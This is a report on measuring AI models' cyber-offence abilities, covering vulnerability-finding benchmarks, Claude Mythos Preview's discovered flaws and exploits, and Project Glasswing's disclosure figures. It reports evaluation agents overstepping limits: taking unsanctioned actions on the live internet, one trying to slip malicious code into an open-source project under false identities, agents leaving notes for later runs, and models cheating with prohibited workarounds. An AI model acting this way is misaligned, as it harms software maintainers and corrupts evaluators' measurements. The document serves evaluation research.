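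### Planted, recent and unknown flaws

Examiners can reduce the role of memory in three ways, each with a different cost.

| Type of flaw | Could the model have memorised it? | Can examiners count the flaws it missed? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted for the test | No, until someone publishes the test | Yes | It may be unlike real flaws. |
| Real, but published after training | Only if the details leaked early | Yes, among the published flaws | There are few, and they soon go out of date. |
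| Unknown to everyone | Almost certainly not | No | People have to check the reports. |

Planting flaws gives benchmark designers the most control, because they can choose the difficulty, hide several flaws of the same type, and include projects with none to measure false alarms. But a flaw written for a contest may be easier to notice than one that programmers overlooked for years. A few of the flaws in DARPA's competition were labeled "flag" and could be fixed by little more than deleting the marked code. Once planted flaws are published, models can also train on them. DARPA arranged for the release of the competition's tasks, so later models may have done so.

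Recently published flaws come from real software, and their fixes can be used to check a model's answers. To compare models fairly, testers need enough flaws published after each model's training cutoff and have to keep the agent from looking them up. As with new coding tasks, a model might score lower on recent flaws because they are harder rather than because it had memorised the older ones.

Finding unknown flaws is the most direct evidence of discovery, and Anthropic tested its models this way on Firefox and on about a thousand open-source projects. *CyberGym* reports an early example, in which two models searched the current versions of 431 projects without a description of any flaw. GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, which people traced to 22 previously unreported flaws. GPT-4.1 triggered 16 crashes, which came from 7 unreported flaws. Both models found four of the same flaws, so the total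 was 25.

In this case, the model with the higher benchmark score also found more unknown flaws. Known-flaw scores therefore carry some information about discovery, although two models are too few to show how much. Without an answer key, nobody knows whether the 431 projects contained 50 other flaws of this kind or 5,000, so neither model has a discovery rate. Examiners also cannot repeat the test fairly with a newer model, because maintainers fix the flaws that earlier models found, and the remaining ones are harder to detect.

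### How live internet access can spoil a test

All three remedies fail if the agent can look up the answer during the test. A public vulnerability record may describe the flaw better than the examiners intended, and the project's website may offer the fix. A high score would then partly measure how well the agent searches the web. DARPA avoided this in its final, where the systems worked in an isolated environment, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

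AISI used to allow open internet access in its cyber ranges, because a human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs from July 2026, in which AISI tested seven models on two ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

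The incident also made the test less reliable as a measurement. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them, so their runs were no longer independent attempts under equal conditions. If the first of ten runs finds a solution and posts it online, the other nine may succeed without solving anything, and the usual formulas for sampling error no longer apply. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, so a failure in those runs shows little about the model's ability.

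AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations that same month, after Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

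Models can still take shortcuts without the connection. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another set of AISI's cyber tests sometimes used workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited. Examiners therefore also have to read the records of successful runs, as the judges in *ExploitGym* do, before counting a captured secret as a solved task.

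## Claude Mythos Preview's search for unknown vulnerabilities

An agent cannot look up a vulnerability that nobody has published. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, its researchers therefore relied less on benchmarks of known flaws and more on searches of current software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe several weeks of this work by a small team. Their examples include three old flaws:

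- a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network
- a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of a file server
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker crash a program that uses it

The team reported thousands more flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by then, so the team withheld most of the details.

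### What people did and what the model did

| Step | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the software | People | Picked the projects to search |
| Setting up | People | Put the program and its source code on a machine without internet access |
| Giving the instruction | People | Wrote a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability |
| Deciding where to look | Model | Rated files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw |
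| Searching | Model | Read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and wrote a report or concluded that there was no flaw |
| First review | Model | Judged in a separate run whether each report was real and interesting |
| Triage | People | Sorted the reports and had outside experts check the most serious ones |
| Disclosure | People | Sent the checked reports to the maintainers |

Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw "fully autonomously", meaning that no person took part after the initial request. Nobody told the model which part of the program was faulty or whether a suspicion was worth pursuing, so the search fits the usual definition of autonomous discovery. The model also had much less help than in *CyberGym*, where agents receive a description of the flaw. But people had designed the whole procedure, including the file ratings and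 the separate review, and had used the same harness in earlier searches.

The amount of human help also varied. Carlini and colleagues say that "almost all" of the vulnerabilities came from runs without human intervention. For FreeBSD, they also asked the model to write exploits, and it produced a working one after scanning hundreds of files for several hours. An outside company had shown that Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. For some web browsers, Mythos Preview found the flaws and built a first exploit on its own, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious.

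A critic on the blog flyingpenguin argues that Opus 4.6 had already found the FreeBSD flaw and asks whether Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with the older model's work. The known dates are consistent with Anthropic's account but do not prove it. Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February. According to its disclosure record for the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), Anthropic told FreeBSD's maintainers on 19 March.

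### Crashes, exploits and failures

Carlini and colleagues compared models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. They graded the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

| Worst crash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
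|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 each | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 each, at tier 3 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes, but only about 8.5% of its runs ended in one. The ten tier-5 results were in ten separate, fully patched programs. Luck is unlikely to explain them, because a model that averaged three such results per 7,000 runs would score zero only about 5% of the time, and ten or more far less often. Google's fuzzing programs test these projects constantly, so the result also suggests that the model can find flaws that fuzzing misses, an ability *CyberGym* cannot measure well.

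The Firefox experiment tested whether models could turn known flaws into working exploits. The flaws were a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. Anthropic describes the test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, so Mythos Preview's success rate was about 72%. The trials left out the browser's sandbox, a defence that limits the damage an attacker can do, so none of these exploits would have been enough to take over a user's computer.

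Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. In a second version of the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, but its full success rate fell to 4.4%, according to flyingpenguin. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview could use four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The 72% figure is good evidence that the model reliably recognises and exploits the best opportunity it has, which may be all an attacker needs, but it does not mean that the model could exploit 72% of the flaws in a browser.

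Mythos Preview failed at some harder tasks. It found many flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not built a working remote exploit for any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did build exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. Anthropic also reports that when an outside tester tried an early version of the model on a well-configured, fully updated sandbox, the model found no new way out.

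### Recognising a flaw and finding one

There is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better than older models at building exploits than that it was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence up to June. After the model appeared, it reports, 21 large organisations disclosed more high and critical vulnerabilities, 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

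Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, goes further and argues that small, cheap models can do much of this work. Fort's company, AISLE, runs a competing system for finding vulnerabilities. AISLE gave eight such models the faulty FreeBSD function with some background on how the program uses it, and all eight recognised the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight models fully explained it.

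After a reader's objection, Fort repeated the FreeBSD test with the repaired function as well. Six models examined each version three times:

| Version | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty function | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Repaired function | 6 of 18 | 12 |

Only one model was right every time. The others readily called code vulnerable but were poor at judging whether it was. In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview had to scan hundreds of files. A model that wrongly flagged two-thirds of 300 files without flaws would produce 200 false reports alongside the real one. Fort replies that a good system around the model would filter these out, and describes the experiments as narrow tests rather than full searches. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes a similar objection to the original test, in which AISLE told the models which code to examine and gave them hints. Fort's results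 therefore show that recognising a flaw in a short piece of code no longer requires a leading model, but they provide little evidence about searching for one.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Its skill at building exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and dangerous. The gap between Mythos Preview and public models has also narrowed. Epoch AI cites a later Anthropic test on OSS-Fuzz projects in which Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 61.5%. Both rates are much higher than those in the April study, so the two tests must have had different conditions.

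### What a coding score predicts

Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Percentages are hard to compare between a test that both models usually pass and one that the older model nearly always fails, so the table also gives the odds, which are successes divided by failures. On Verified, the odds rose from 4.2 (80.8/19.2) for Opus 4.6 to 15.4 (93.9/6.1) for Mythos Preview.

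| Test | Skill | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing bugs | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger changes to software | 53.4% | 77.8% | 3.1 times |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 67% | 83% | 2.4 times |
| OSS-Fuzz projects, tiers 1 and 2 | Finding unknown crashes | 250 to 275 of 7,000 | 595 of 7,000 | About 2.4 times |
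| ExploitGym | Exploiting known flaws | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | 12 times |
| Firefox 147 | Exploiting known flaws | 2 of several hundred | 181 of 250 | More than 300 times |

By this measure, the models improved about as much at coding as at reproducing flaws and causing crashes, but they improved much more at building exploits. Someone who knew only the two coding scores would have expected Mythos Preview to be better at security work, but not to succeed so often where Opus 4.6 had almost always failed.

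The reason may be that an exploit, like the long projects in SWE-Marathon, requires many steps in a row, so a modest gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing. The same gain helps much less with a short repair, which takes fewer steps.

The *CyberGym* row is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6. With that figure, the odds would increase only 1.7 times. Epoch AI also considers the benchmark nearly saturated, partly because about 5% of the flaw descriptions are too vague.

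Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train the model for these security skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That would explain why the scores rose together. But two models from one company are too few to show how closely coding and security skills are linked, and a comparison between companies suggests the link is weak. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Verified in tests by Vals AI, and Opus 4.6 scored a similar 80.8% in tests by Anthropic. Yet GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the flaws in *ExploitGym*, while Opus 4.6 exploited only 15.

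Estimates of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend have also varied with the choice of tests. *How good is Mythos?* found that the model was at most a few weeks ahead in security but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI later combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put the model about seven months ahead (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI says the earlier estimates were lower because some tests had used an early version of the model and many of the first benchmarks were so easy that they could not separate it from GPT-5.5.

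### What it costs to find one serious flaw

Carlini and colleagues ran their harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of less than $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of finding such a flaw includes the failed runs.

Let *c* be the average cost of a run and *p* the chance that a run finds a flaw this serious. The expected cost of finding one is

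*c*/*p*

With *c* = $20 and *p* = 1/1,000, this comes to $20,000. Someone who spent only $50 could afford two runs and would have about a 0.2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a thousand runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so more than a third of thousand-run searches would find nothing this serious.

These figures are calculated as if the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, but the agents started with different files, the most suspicious first. The estimate of *p* is also very unreliable because it is based on a single success. A true rate anywhere from 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000 could plausibly have produced the same result, which would put the expected cost anywhere from about $3,600 to $800,000.

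The OpenBSD search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average cost would be about $500 each, but Carlini and colleagues do not say how many had been confirmed by experts or how serious they were. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities as well as the 16-year-old one, which the researchers do not consider critical.

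These amounts exclude the work of the people who built the harness, checked the reports and dealt with maintainers. That work grows with every report the model writes, so human time may become a larger part of the cost as models get cheaper.

### Could the model have remembered the flaws?

A model that exploits an older flaw may be recalling a published description from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in Linux, it referred to published instructions in a few cases. They argue that this cannot happen with a zero-day, because the training data cannot have described a flaw that nobody knew about, and so the discovery must be genuine.

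This means the model can't have simply repeated a published account of the same flaw in the same program, but it may have read about a similar flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) is the public record of a flaw in Kerberos, a widely used login system, that let an attacker crash a service and probably run code on it. The FreeBSD flaw is the same general type of error in code that does the same job. Judging by its age, the FreeBSD flaw was introduced about two years after the Kerberos record appeared.

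Mythos Preview had very probably seen the Kerberos record in training, which may have helped it recognise the FreeBSD flaw. The discovery would still be just as useful, because people missed the flaw for those 17 years even though they could have read the same record. But it would be weaker evidence of the model's ability, because noticing a known pattern in a new place is easier than working out a new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the model's exploits combine well-known techniques, and add that most human researchers work the same way.

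Unannounced fixes are another possible source. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without telling anyone, or without realising that it was a security problem. Such a fix could point to the same flaw in a different program, because open-source projects often copy code from one another. It would not help a model find the flaw in the same program, since the researchers searched current versions, which would already include the fix. For example, one project may quietly repair a function that another project copied years ago. A model trained on both could notice that the copy lacks the repair. The second project's maintainers would rightly call the flaw a zero-day, even if the first project's repair had been public for years.

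Researchers could test for memory of related flaws by searching the histories of related projects for similar fixes after each discovery. They could also disguise the code before the search, as Chen and colleagues did with the projects in SWE-bench. But such memory probably doesn't explain the gap between the models. Opus 4.6 had presumably trained on much of the same public code and old security records, yet it got past the second tier only once in 7,000 runs.

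### Why memory errors are easy to confirm

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the memory it should be using. This is a mistake in any program, so a checking tool can monitor a program as it runs and raise an alarm when it happens. If the model's demonstration sets off the alarm, people know the error is real without having to trust the model's explanation.

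This makes false positives rare. Carlini and colleagues had sent 112 reports from Opus 4.6 to Firefox's developers, who confirmed every one, so the true-positive rate for such reports is probably above 97%. The team had not found any false positives in FFmpeg either. The alarm shows only that the error exists, so someone still has to judge how much harm an attacker could do with it.

Logic flaws are much harder to check. They occur when a program does something that its security rules should forbid, such as letting a user log in without a password. The program may still use its memory correctly, in which case the tool reports nothing, and someone has to know what the program should have done to recognize the flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including ways to log in without the right credentials and weaknesses in encryption libraries that let an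 attacker forge certificates. They say they cannot confirm these as reliably as memory errors, and they give no separate true-positive rate for them. The near-perfect record on memory errors therefore doesn't show that the model would be as accurate about logic flaws in a bank's website or a company's billing rules.

Outside experts reviewed 198 of the reports, and their review is the study's best evidence about the reports as a whole. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if this rate of agreement held for the remaining reports, they would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

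Chance would change the 89% by only a few points, but the 198 reports may not be typical. The model had reviewed the findings and removed some of the weaker ones, and the team sent the most serious of the rest to the experts first. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output, readers cannot tell whether the published examples are representative. The April estimate was therefore a forecast that Anthropic could test only as outside experts and maintainers worked through the reports in the following months.

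Because the team could not publish the details, it posted digital fingerprints of some reports and promised to release the documents later. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can practically produce a different file with the same code. It proves that Anthropic had the document when the fingerprint was posted, but not that the flaw described in it was real. For the FreeBSD flaw, Anthropic recorded the fingerprint on 20 March and published the matching file on 2 June.

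The model may also do worse on unfamiliar software, such as the code in industrial control systems and medical devices or a small bank's custom software. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that language models perform best on material like their training data, which includes Linux, the major browsers and popular open-source projects. Anthropic's published examples come mostly from software of this kind. Unfamiliar software might also be easier to attack, because fewer people have examined it.

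### HAWK and a discovery with more human help

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher also found a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes are mathematical methods for proving who sent a message. HAWK's designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would remain secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took about 60 hours of work and cost roughly $100,000.

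The weakness was in the scheme's mathematics, not in a program. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long for the same security. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

Anthropic calls this work "semi-autonomous". The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. He or she mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as unworkable before another succeeded with it.

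In a second result, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. The weakened version has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Anthropic describes the discovery as fully autonomous in one place and almost entirely autonomous in another. But people sent the model several messages during the work, encouraging it when it treated the problem as hopeless, suggesting the 7-round version and refusing to let it switch to an easier target. By the definition in the April study, this would not count as fully autonomous.

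| | OpenBSD | HAWK | Weakened AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human input during the search | None after the first instruction | Occasional advice | Several messages about goals and persistence |
| Cost of using the model | Under $20,000 | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Main result | A remote crash | A much faster attack on a scheme not yet in use | An attack 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical |
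| How people could check it | Run the demonstration | Run the attack | Work through the mathematics |

HAWK's designers were impressed but consider the model's contribution a final step. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Ducas, as saying three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack with a colleague, believes in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Later that week, a person reached similar results. Ducas thinks finding the right direction is the harder part, and human researchers had already done much of that.

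Experts had not found this step during the two years of review, though it may look modest in hindsight. But the model began with a thorough search of the published research, so the result is better evidence that it can complete a promising line of work than that it can start one. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition because a secure version would be too inefficient to compete.

Anthropic does not say how many other schemes the model attacked without success, so the $100,000 is the cost of one known success, like the $50 for the OpenBSD run. Anthropic does report smaller advances against weakened versions of two other ciphers and minor gains on three more methods.

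The results took very different amounts of work to check. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key. The attack on weakened AES is far too slow to run. The model developed it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct.

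## Project Glasswing: how many reported vulnerabilities were confirmed and fixed

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers can use them. Anthropic started the programme when it announced Mythos Preview, and gave the model to about 50 organisations. By late May, the model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software alone. People had checked about 1,900 of these and confirmed nine in ten, but maintainers had fixed only 97.

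### Partners' software and open-source software

Partners in the programme, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic searches open-source projects and had examined more than 1,000 by May.

Anthropic reported that within a month most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and that together they had found more than ten thousand. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its staff considered the false-positive rate lower than that of human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

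Outsiders can't check these counts because Anthropic publishes neither the individual flaws nor the method of rating them. Anthropic also credits the ten thousand to itself and its partners in one place and to the partners alone in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes Anthropic's own findings.

For the open-source search, Anthropic publishes a dashboard showing how many flaws have reached each stage, and a ledger listing each flaw it has reported or plans to report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade press article, notes that the open-source search is the only part of the programme that outsiders can measure.

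### From 23,019 candidates to 75 serious flaws fixed

One of six outside security firms normally checks each flaw before the maintainers receive a report. The table combines counts of flaws of every severity from Anthropic's May dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) with the figures for serious flaws that Anthropic announced the same day.

| Stage on 22 May 2026 | All flaws | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
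| Reported by the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,900 | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | Not given | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

"Disclosed" here means reported to maintainers in private, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, pointed out to other security specialists.

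The rows do not follow one group of flaws from start to finish. Security firms or Anthropic had checked only 467 of the 1,596 disclosed flaws. Anthropic had sent the other 1,129 to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. The 530 disclosed flaws counted as high or critical include 175 of these unchecked flaws, so up to a third of the 530 were serious only according to the model's rating.

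Anthropic had disclosed 530 confirmed serious flaws but had not yet disclosed another 827. Many flaws remained unfixed because the software's maintainers did not know about them.

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws they knew about (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). The overall repair rate of 6% is low partly because most of the reports concerned less serious flaws.

### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

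Anthropic projected that the model's 6,202 high or critical reports would turn out to include nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity. It multiplied the total by the share that the reviewers had confirmed:

6,202 × 1,094/1,752 ≈ 3,873

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked reports are as good as the 1,752 checked ones. If the reviewers had picked reports at random, it would have a narrow range of about 3,750 to 4,000. But Anthropic gives priority to the most serious reports, and in the April study Carlini and colleagues also sent those to experts first. The remaining reports may therefore be weaker. The table shows how the total depends on their quality.

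| Share of unchecked reports that are high or critical | Projected total |
|---|---|
| 62.4%, as in the checked reports | 3,873 |
| 50% | 3,319 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 20% | 1,984 |

Even the most pessimistic row gives nearly 2,000 serious flaws. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 flaws the model rated medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise such ratings.

Not all of the projected flaws would be new, though. Anthropic counts a report as a true positive if the flaw is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, describes a later check in which security testers examined 97 high or critical findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 were real but duplicates, and rejected one. By Anthropic's definition,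 the true-positive rate would be 99%, but only 88% of the findings were both new and worth reporting.

### VulnCheck's reading of the ledger

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has used the ledger to argue that the programme achieves much less than its totals suggest. It published its count in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and followed it in November with *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026).

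| Count | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings claimed | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

Garrity calculated in September that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings. The ledger also listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, so Garrity questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%. By November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, but the ledger showed only 15 more fixes, numbers that VulnCheck called damning.

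Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the dispute. But the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) weakens some of VulnCheck's conclusions.

In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck wrongly took the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic discovered in the autumn that it had reported many flaws more than once. In early October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, according to Poireault. By November the dashboard showed 3,225, after Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The correction shows that volunteers had received many reports they did not need.

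The 419 withdrawn findings are not all false alarms either. Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the report, if it learns that the flaw was already known, or if an edit to the details creates a new entry.

Between VulnCheck's two counts, the number of patched flaws rose by 208 on the dashboard but by only 15 in the ledger, so the fixes did not stall as much as the ledger suggests. VulnCheck is right that the two records do not match. The dashboard counts every patch that Anthropic knows of, and KIberblick notes that only 217 of the 629 patched flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The usual 45-day wait between a patch and publication might explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because Anthropic had already counted 421 patches by early September.

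The percentages also depend on which total is used. VulnCheck divides fixes by all findings, most of which no maintainer has seen. By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, or 12.4%. This is about twice the rate in May, but still low.

VulnCheck also found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026, and evidence that attackers had exploited two of these flaws. The number exploited is a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws were, because the programme aims to fix them before attackers learn of them.

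### How serious the flaws were

Anthropic and VulnCheck report very different levels of agreement with the model's severity ratings. In the November dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that outside firms gave the same rating as the model for 88.0% of 1,868 flaws. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The model therefore rated at least 40% of those flaws high or critical when the maintainers did not.

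Anthropic's figure covers only flaws that are in the ledger, and this probably makes the agreement look better than it is:

| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | Number | Also high or critical according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All that reviewers had confirmed as real by May | 1,587 | 1,094 (69%) |
| Those in the November comparison | 1,430 | 1,373 (96%) |

By May, reviewers had lowered 493 ratings to medium or low. The November comparison contains only 57 such cases, even though it covers five more months of work, probably because Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first and many downgraded flaws were therefore never added to the ledger. The 88% agreement therefore can't be applied to all the model's findings.

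In the same comparison, the model had rated 438 flaws medium or low, and the firms raised 38 of them to high or critical. The model therefore also underrates some flaws, although overrating has been the larger problem.

Maintainers' ratings are also limited, because they usually exist only for flaws with a published advisory. Garrity doesn't say how many flaws the 51.3% is based on. Maintainers know how people use their software, so they can recognise a flaw that matters only in a rare configuration. But projects follow different rules, and Anthropic points out that one maintainer may rate a flaw critical that another would rate low. The ledger omits the individual CVSS judgments behind each rating, so outsiders can't tell whether the model misunderstood a flaw or applied a different standard.

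### Why maintainers had fixed so few flaws

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers had released patches without announcing them, and many maintainers were already overloaded. Another possible reason, based on VulnCheck's criticism, is that many reports were wrong or unimportant.

The disclosure period was a good explanation for why so many reports were unpatched in May, but not in November. By then, maintainers had been given more than five months to deal with the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% would have remained unpatched, though some of them were probably duplicates. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases because it can include only flaws that maintainers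 had already patched.

The evidence that maintainers were overloaded is better. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, although some of the newer reports may have been too recent to have received a reply. Companies fixing their own code worked much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw can also change the code.

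Unannounced patches probably explain less. Anthropic uses Claude to look for them, and 9 of the 97 patches it knew of in May had no advisory. For the recorded repair rate to be half the true rate by November, Anthropic would have had to miss another 629 patches. Garrity also found 18 flaws in the ledger that did not count as fixes because maintainers had patched them before Anthropic reported them.

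Minor and mistaken reports probably account for a large part of the gap. Of the 1,129 unchecked reports that Anthropic had sent by May, the model had rated 954 as medium or low severity, and a volunteer with little time could reasonably leave those for later. Some reports were also wrong. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 because the flaws described were not vulnerabilities. Other projects had better experiences. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, who found Anthropic's reports, including unchecked ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better.

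Maintainers fixed few of the lesser flaws because they had more urgent work. Overload and the disclosure period better explain the 455 serious flaws that maintainers knew about but had not patched by May.

### A backlog that grows faster than people can check it

*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated in June that Anthropic, at its early pace, would need about 2.4 years to report all its findings. The backlog has grown since then. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates a day and outside firms reviewed about 27, so the number of unreviewed candidates rose from about 21,000 to 31,600.

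Anthropic responded in October with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the company's limited capacity to check findings as the main obstacle. Maintainers who join learn of flaws sooner but must check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already receive more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified serious flaws.

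GitHub and Microsoft took the opposite approach in a trial with six open-source projects. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports before sending them to maintainers, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). This spares volunteers a great deal of work, but someone still has to pay for the checking. In August, Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, whose purposes include grants for patching flaws in widely used projects (TNW, 2026).

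### What Anthropic withholds

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but found it strange that almost none had patches. He called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem" because readers had to take the company's word for its results.

Publishing the details of unpatched flaws could alert attackers, which justifies withholding them but does not justify all of Anthropic's other omissions. For example, the company could explain how it chose the reports for review, or publish the reviewers' results for each batch, without identifying any flaw. Readers could then judge whether the projection of 3,900 was reasonable.

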